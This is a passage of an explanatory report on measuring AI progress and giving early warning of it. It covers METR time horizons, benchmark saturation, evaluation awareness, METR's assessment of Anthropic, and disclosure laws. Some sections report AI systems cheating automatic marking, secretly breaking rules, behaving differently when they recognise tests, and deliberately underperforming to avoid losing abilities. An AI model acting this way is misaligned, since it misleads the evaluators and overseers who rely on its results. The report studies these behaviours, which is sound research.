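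Measures prepared in advance need a trigger. Katja Grace responded to the fire-alarm problem by proposing that people agree on thresholds before anyone reaches them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all set thresholds for automated AI research in their safety policies, but each company judges for itself whether a model has reached one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level at which its published metrics would trigger limits. Even if the share of research that Claude leads doubled again, that figure alone would not oblige Anthropic to do anything.

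## Can tests still measure the most capable systems?

Any limit on automated AI research would need a measurement to trigger it, as would Castro's levels of AGI or Etzioni's canaries. But most tests have a ceiling. In 2025 and 2026, the best models came close to the maximum score on several hard tests within about a year, and the best-known measure of AI progress stopped giving reliable figures for the newest models.

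### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Most benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) give a percentage, which means little to anyone who doesn't know the questions. A time is easier to understand and allows comparisons between models from very different years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a time horizon of about two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about three hours for GPT-5, from 2025.

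METR's method has four steps:

1. Collect tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark, and pay skilled people to do them. The length of a task is the average time of the people who succeeded (a geometric mean, which limits the effect of one very slow person). If nobody has completed the task, a researcher estimates its length.
2. Have the model attempt each task several times, and mark each attempt as a pass or a fail.
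3. Fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. Find the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR (2026) gives the curve in a form equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. The other two numbers describe the model: h is its 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer.

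Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of three tasks, which take a person 15 minutes, one hour and four hours. It succeeds eight times on the first task, five times on the second and twice on the third. A curve with h at one hour and β at 1 predicts success rates of 80%, 50% and 20%, which match these results exactly. The model's 50% time horizon is therefore one hour, and its 80% time horizon is 15 minutes.

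METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects some common misreadings. A one-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about an hour, and AI usually finishes these several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. On tasks with lengths near its own horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so an employee who already knew the code might need much less time.

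### Where the method runs out

METR can place the 50% point reliably only if it has enough tasks that the model usually fails. METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January 2026. Of these, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the other 26. No task was longer than 30 hours.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was already close to this ceiling. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval that Lee gives as 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed an earlier estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. When METR excluded the publicly available tasks, the 12-hour estimate fell to about 7.

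Another of METR's checks showed that a model with strictly better results can receive a lower score. When METR changed Opus 4.6's data to give it a perfect record on tasks under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model had occasionally failed very easy tasks, and these failures had made the fitted curve flatter, so that it crossed 50% at a longer task length.

In May 2026, METR could estimate the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, only as "at least 16 hours". It added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Such a result can show that a model has passed a 16-hour threshold, but it can't distinguish a time horizon of 20 hours from one of 200.

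OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a different problem that June because it often cheated by finding ways to pass the automatic marking without doing the task as intended. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. None of the three is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability, while counting it as a success credits the model with skills it may not have. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that users of OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had to worry about the same behaviour, though he gave no rates.

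Longer tasks would let tests measure more capable systems, but they are expensive and the gain is temporary. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's rates, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. If horizons double every four months, raising the test's ceiling from 40 hours to 160 would keep it useful for only another eight months.

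METR has still tried to measure the most capable systems, and published an update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than those in the earlier collection, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

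METR has also tried a measure that does not depend on passing or failing and has no maximum score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which people and AI produce the same improvement for the same money. Below that budget, AI produces more improvement than people do. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, though this figure is very uncertain. Six AI models had up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons were between zero and $3,300.

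### How long hard benchmarks last

Ordinary benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that the best models score so close to the top that the benchmark no longer separates them. When researchers published the MMLU exam questions in 2020, the best model scored 43.9%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and scores then levelled off around 90%. Lee explains that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating.

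Three later benchmarks were supposed to last longer. FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research group Epoch AI, contains research-level mathematics problems. ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which looks for problems that are easy for people but hard for AI. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver must work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new one. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, in which the player must discover the rules and the aim.

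| Benchmark | Launch | Best score at launch | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Under 5% | 84.6%, Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | 11 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | About 0.5% | 62.7% or 99.9%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Under 6 months |

The two ARC-AGI-3 scores came out on the same day, for the same model. They differ because ARC Prize used two harnesses. A harness is the software that presents a test to a model, keeps track of what has happened and carries out the model's actions. The lower score comes from a standard harness that ARC Prize uses for every company's models, and the higher one comes from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage long records of earlier moves.

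The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, because without it a better score might reflect only better software around the model. But a programme meant to give early warning needs to measure what a model can do with the best software available, since its developer and many of its users will have that software. A programme that tested Astra only on the standard harness would have concluded that scores on the benchmark could still rise a lot.

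In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors that affected 42% of the problems across all tiers. The top tier shrank from 50 problems to 43, so the launch score and the later score come from slightly different tests. OpenAI had also paid for much of FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems, which is a potential conflict of interest when the test is used on OpenAI's own models. Neither fact comes close to explaining a rise from 5% to 97.6%. According to the Chinese technology site QbitAI, Astra then solved the only top-tier problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

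The collapse of all three benchmarks did not settle whether AGI had arrived. ARC Prize said it was not claiming Astra was AGI, and people can always say these tests were easier than they looked, as they said of Go.

### One scale from many benchmarks

A benchmark can tell models apart only if they score somewhere in the middle. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a bad model and a terrible one may both score zero, and two very good models of different ability may both score 100%. To address this, the paper combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

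The statistical method resembles the one that exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers. Each model has an ability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a number α for how sharply scores rise with ability. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

so a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then looks for the values of C, D and α that best match all the known results.

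Intermediate models make it possible to compare old models with new ones. Suppose an early model scores 30% on an easy benchmark and zero on a hard one, while a recent model scores 100% and 50%. Neither benchmark alone can measure the gap between the two models. But if a third model scores 90% on the easy benchmark and 10% on the hard one, its results show roughly how much harder the second benchmark is, so researchers can place the other two models on the same scale.

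The index is useful for ranking models and for showing whether progress has sped up or slowed down. Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The index is also harder to distort than any single test, because a company that trains its model for one benchmark raises the model's index score only a little.

The scale of Epoch's index is arbitrary. Epoch set it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and no score corresponds to AGI or superintelligence. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at law can get the same score as one that is fairly good at both. The index also can't measure an ability that none of its benchmarks tests.

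The formula also doesn't remove the ceiling. If a model gets nearly everything right on every benchmark, the formula can rank it above the others but can't measure by how much. Epoch needs a steady supply of harder tests to prevent this.

Some people use the index to extend METR's chart beyond what METR can measure. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five points on the index corresponded to a doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR had tested. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate may be right, but it assumes that the old relationship holds for models that nobody has tested on enough tasks of that length.

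### Abilities that appear suddenly

Even a good scale gives little warning if dangerous abilities appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities, such as adding three-digit numbers, that appeared only in larger models. Scores stayed near zero or no better than guessing as models grew, then rose sharply beyond a certain size. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the results of smaller models.

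Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a model gets each step right with probability p. If it earns a mark only when all ten are right, its score is p¹⁰:

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
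|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

The left-hand column rises steadily, while the right-hand column stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gave credit for nearly correct answers. They also produced apparent jumps in the abilities of image-recognition models by choosing similarly strict scoring methods.

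This was a strong reply to the claim that the jumps were unpredictable, but much of the practical worry remains. Someone who uses AI for a ten-step cyberattack needs all ten steps to work, so the strict score is the one that matters, and it does jump. Testers can use the smooth score to anticipate the jump only if they have been recording it beforehand.

Later work has had some success at prediction. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had forecast GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from models that used no more than a thousandth of its computing power. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues showed in 2024 that results from weaker public models could predict several supposedly emergent abilities in stronger ones. Charlie Snell and colleagues further trained small models on examples of a task they could not yet do. The ability then appeared earlier, which helped the researchers predict when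 ordinary models would acquire it. In the best cases, they could do this for models using up to four times as much computing power. Epoch estimated that the computing power used to train the largest models was then growing four- or fivefold a year, so the method would give at best about a year's notice.

The dispute isn't over, though. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that performance on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until a model's overall error in predicting text fell below a threshold, even when they used smooth scores. Developers now also train models extensively after the stage these studies examined. Every successful forecast was for a task somebody had already chosen, so Yampolskiy's point about abilities that nobody thinks to test still stands.

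### Models that recognise a test

The methods so far rest on the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, undermines this assumption. Joe Needham and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) by showing models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use and asking which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

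Models also sometimes say during a test that they think they are being tested. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did so in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated set of behavioural tests. This is a minimum for how often the model suspected a test, since it may do so without saying so. By February 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had stopped an assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The model recognised tests so often that Apollo decided it could learn little about the model's real tendencies without much more work.

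A model can behave differently when it recognises a test. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo, OpenAI's o3 model secretly broke rules in about 13% of test runs, and special training reduced this to 0.4%. But the training also made the model more likely to reason about being tested, and further experiments showed that this reasoning also reduced the rule-breaking. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model doesn't think it is being tested.

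The more serious problem for early warning is that a model might deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. In a 2024 experiment, Apollo let Claude 3.5 Sonnet find documents implying that a high score in arithmetic would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. Its accuracy was 34%, compared with 99% when the documents gave it a reason to do well. Because the experimenters arranged the incentive, the result shows that a model can underperform on purpose but is little evidence of how often models do so in practice.

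In late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute ran a more demanding exercise. One team prepared a set of models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. The most dependable way to recover a model's hidden ability was to train it briefly on the task, and even one correct example could be enough. But this training sometimes also improved models that had not been underperforming, so a higher score did not prove that a model had hidden its ability. The method would miss fewer underperforming models but raise more false alarms, and it requires permission to retrain the model.

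There is no good evidence that sandbagging has distorted the main measures of progress. Developers train models to score well, and most scores have risen quickly. A model would have more reason to underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, where a high score could delay its release or lead to new restrictions. An early-warning programme would rely most on those tests.

### What imperfect measures can still show

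A measure can be wrong about every model and still show the trend correctly. If METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans were all twice the true values, every model's time horizon would also be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses METR's data to test how much its results depend on estimates of human task times. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it is often based on a few people or a guess. Allowing for an error as large as the typical difference between people could make time horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised time horizons by 28–47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

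The trend could still understate growth if METR hired better programmers for its harder tasks, because those tasks would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR. More generally, errors that change from year to year can distort the trend, and the rise in cheating is an obvious example.

The difficulty of a tenfold increase in task length can also depend on the starting point. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A burst of apparent progress could come partly from models moving through the range where longer tasks are barely harder.

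Researchers can check one measure against another if the two don't share the same faults. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR looked at other kinds of work, including driving and using ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential growth, although the horizons themselves differed greatly. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but saw no clear change on a fourth, which was based on unusual machine-learning problems. These results make it very unlikely that the general improvement is an illusion.

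But most of these measures share a fault. The three that accelerated were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can easily train models to improve. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks rarely require coordination with others or careful use of limited resources, and that few penalise mistakes. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far, since a model that can't do a simplified version of a job is unlikely to manage the real one. But he is right that success on the simplified version doesn't show that a model can do the real job.

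Figures from real work support part of his criticism. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that its AI agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. From this update and similar data from Google, Naam calculates 80% time horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates that combine METR's chart with the Epoch index are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's time horizon has grown much more slowly than the benchmarks would predict.

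Benchmarks and real work both show that AI is improving, but they give different estimates of how fast it is improving and what it can do now. An alarm with a fixed threshold depends on the estimate of current ability.

Measuring the rest of research, such as deciding what is worth studying, will be harder. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI and had its own researchers judge the results. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none of the designs useful, although they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

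## Can outsiders see models that have not been released?

Outside testers can't measure a model they can't access. AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, and never release some of them, so people who follow only public releases see progress late. The delay matters more if the unreleased models are helping to build their successors. In 2026, Anthropic let METR study this kind of work, with what METR called unprecedented access to internal data.

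### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up was due to AI, and whether some obstacle would soon stop it. According to a news summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff.

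Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, estimates of how efficient its algorithms had become, headcounts, staff surveys and records of its spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews, which excluded the most sensitive topics. The two Anthropic researchers who worked most closely with METR collected data and did some of the analysis, according to passages of the assessment that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes.

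*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not try out the unreleased models or ask to. It therefore had to rely on the scores Anthropic gave it. Anthropic also declined a few requests for data. Midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

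METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

### About twice the earlier pace

Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Some of the team disagreed. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a checkable result. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

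The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Brinsa explains that the confidence interval covers errors in each model's score but not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include. The result also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, which determines whether ten points at the top of the index represent as much progress as ten points lower down. Under other assumptions, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

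METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the pooled figure may be the misleading one. METR also warned that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

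### What the unreleased models added

Outsiders already had a hint that progress was speeding up. Anthropic calculated that its models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year on the index until Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend line, about five months ahead of the trend. But Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that Anthropic released afterwards, was only about one point above the line. People could reasonably conclude that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and that the pace of progress had not changed.

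Later models would distinguish a one-off jump from a lasting change. After a one-off jump, they would stay about five months ahead of the old line. If the pace had risen to 1.9 times the old rate, the gap would keep growing, by about 12 points over a year.

METR had data on three later, unreleased models, which it knew only by Anthropic's codenames: Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October respectively, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. To put released and unreleased models on one timeline, METR dated each model by when it became available to most of Anthropic's staff.

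Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR's figure, 1.9, was higher because it included the new unreleased models. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either number. It mattered more that the extra models made a lasting change look more likely than a one-off jump. Mowshowitz thinks nobody can still defend the one-off explanation once those models are on the chart, but that claim is too strong because METR's range goes down to 1.1.

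How far unreleased models are ahead depends on the measure. Anthropic described one, Model 2, in its August Risk Report, a regular account of the dangers its models pose. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the general index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for the later Mythos 5. He guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not give it many general skills. If so, a general index would understate the company's hidden lead in AI research, the ability that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

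### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's computing power was still growing, but the growth rate had not risen, so this growth could explain continued progress but not the faster pace.

METR thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. By October 2026, it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR called this guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. One person told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that researchers used to skip ideas that took a day or two to implement, and now tried far more of them with AI's help.

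The staff polls gave much larger numbers. In October, employees said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since people had voted with emoji on Slack and had probably not thought hard about their answers.

Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, a company could be moving only twice as fast if about 45% of the time needed to improve a model had gone on things AI could not speed up, such as waiting for a training run.

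AI was mostly helping people rather than replacing them. METR understood that AI working alone could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

METR also found no convincing evidence that a shortage of data, computing power or new algorithmic ideas would stop further progress over the next 12 months. Such a shortage could prevent the feedback loop from sustaining itself. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detail, and it was not confident in its conclusion. An obstacle that appears only in larger training runs might also be missing from a company's existing records.

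### What Anthropic withheld

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of the bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR could still publish its broad conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

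Outsiders can therefore examine the uncertain trend in benchmark scores, but they have to trust METR about AI's share of the acceleration and the lack of bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that this required more trust than was ideal. It also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same files. By contrast, a SETI team that followed the astronomers' declaration would have to publish its data so that other experts could analyse it.

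Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

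This is a reasonable argument against publishing everything, since a list of what speeds up AI research would help every rival, but it is a weak reason to withhold the full report from a government, which could read it in confidence. Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had ordinary business reasons to control what became public. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future by criticising redactions. It criticised them anyway, and its conclusion was less favourable to Anthropic than the company's own account in August.

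### Had Anthropic already crossed its threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous abilities, includes an early-warning threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. The threshold is a doubling of the pace, or two years of progress in one. Reaching it would show that danger could start growing much faster, but not that a model was dangerous.

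In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. Brinsa describes a private version that was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR used the private data to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

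METR published its verdict alongside the main assessment, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold by then, and that the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR thought describing the acceleration as "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

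With estimates this rough, nobody can tell 1.97 from 2. The difference mattered only because Anthropic had set a single threshold and was itself the judge of whether it had been reached. Grace hoped that agreeing on thresholds in advance would prevent arguments later, but in this case the threshold was already set and people still argued about the measurement. A better rule would also specify how sure the company has to be. For example, it could treat the threshold as crossed once there was a one-in-four chance that the true value was above 2. That would cause more false alarms but fewer misses.

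People also have to decide whether to count the whole increase in pace or only the part due to AI. If Anthropic was moving twice as fast in October and AI was responsible for 80% of the increase, the total would meet a threshold of two, but AI's part, a factor of about 1.8, would not. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the assessment and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

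The public learned of the possible crossing about 16 weeks after 15 July, and in that time Anthropic finished training at least two more models. METR (2026) had also found problems with an earlier Risk Report, from February, which it reviewed in May. It judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey whose sample was too small and questions too coarse to show much about risk. It had also overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a lot before AI did all of it.

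McCandlish wrote in November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to determine by how much. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood in relation to the policy. Anthropic does not appear to have published it yet.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

An assessment like METR's covers one company over a few months. In an essay on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a permanent arrangement in which outside evaluators would work inside the leading AI companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would do the same.

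CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had received Anthropic computers, office space and access to the company's internal systems. Their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research spend three weeks testing how well it monitors its internal agents, but it does not appear to have announced a permanent team like Anthropic's.

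The new terms are better for the public than those of the November assessment, which Anthropic says was a separate project. METR can publish findings about risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can redact only certain information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built. How much METR can publish depends largely on how Anthropic interprets the last category, because some of the evidence Anthropic withheld in November concerned algorithms.

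Embedded evaluators could also shorten the delay, because they could notice a new model when staff start using it instead of reading about it in records later. But Anthropic chose the evaluator and can end the arrangement. If METR is the only evaluator, its mistakes or blind spots could also affect most of what the public knows.

In late September, six companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, signed a White House accord that provides for outside auditors. It is voluntary too.

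### What the law requires

Legal duties are harder for a company to abandon. California, New York and the European Union all have rules that can apply to a model before its release, although most of these rules are about accidents or model size.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including unreleased ones. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

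New York's RAISE Act, which resembles the California law, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model meets the test for "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model meets this test when its training uses 10²⁵ operations. Developers plan large training runs well ahead, so the duty can apply before training ends. A scientific panel that advises the EU's AI Office can also raise an alert.

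| Rule | What is reported | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, incidents | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| SB 53, internal use | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another schedule the developer sets |
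| RAISE Act | Safety incidents | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, notification | A model that meets or will meet the systemic-risk test | European Commission | Two weeks |
| EU AI Act, panel alert | A suspected EU-wide risk, or a model that seems to meet the test | EU AI Office | No fixed deadline |

None of these rules would clearly have forced Anthropic to disclose what METR found. A doubling in the pace of research does not count as an incident under them. Most of California's incident categories require that someone was hurt, though one covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test and in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A quarterly summary might mention the acceleration, but the developer writes it, and outsiders cannot request it under California's public-records law.

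Officials would learn from the European notification that a large model exists, but not much about what it can do. It is unclear how far the Act applies to models that a company uses only internally, since most of its duties concern models on the EU market. After an alert from the panel, the Commission can demand documents or test the model itself, which is a stronger power than either American state has. But the panel first needs a reason for suspicion, and for an unreleased model that reason would probably have to come from someone inside the company.

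SB 53 also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers internal use, but each developer decides what its framework contains. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding commitments on internal deployment. Calvin also objected to a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei replied, citing Anthropic's support for SB 53 as evidence of its good faith.

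The standard reports on automation that Chan, Winter and colleagues proposed would fill much of this gap. A law could require each large developer to report its best internal model's scores each quarter, along with the date staff began using the model. With such reports, officials would have seen the trend METR found. The reports could stay confidential, which would meet McCandlish's objection about helping rivals.

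### Employees who want to speak

Whistleblowers can reveal things that a company leaves out of its reports. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter arguing that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough. Those protections mostly cover people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the group involved nothing illegal. A month earlier, OpenAI had released former employees from agreements under which they could have lost their shares in the company for criticising it.

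SB 53 partly addresses their complaint. It protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

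But California's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices that a new model has begun doing most of the research might not qualify. Someone who qualifies might still struggle to show that faster progress is a "specific and substantial danger". The protection is more useful for exposing a known hazard that a company is hiding than for revealing that a company is further ahead than people think.

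In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened an anonymous channel for reports about AI developers. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, but a company that keeps quiet about rapid progress may not have breached the Act.

### Learning about a model from its work

The public sometimes first learns of an unreleased model from its output. In spring 2024, chatbots with strange names appeared on a website where people compare anonymous models, and OpenAI later confirmed that one was a version of GPT-4o, which it released that May. An experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, and the company did not plan to release it for months.

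The largest case came in October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so mathematicians could verify those results without access to the model. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

A correct proof of a hard theorem is better evidence than a company's claim about its own benchmark scores, because anyone with the right skills can check it. It shows that the system could do at least this much, but not how many attempts failed, how much people helped or how long the company had been using the model before it published. The company also chooses which results to release, and when, and it has more reason to publish a theorem than a method for training better models.

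## Could a secret project be found by its chips, power and people?

A government or company building the world's most capable AI in secret would file no reports and let no evaluators in. Anyone looking for the project would have to rely on the traces it could not avoid leaving.

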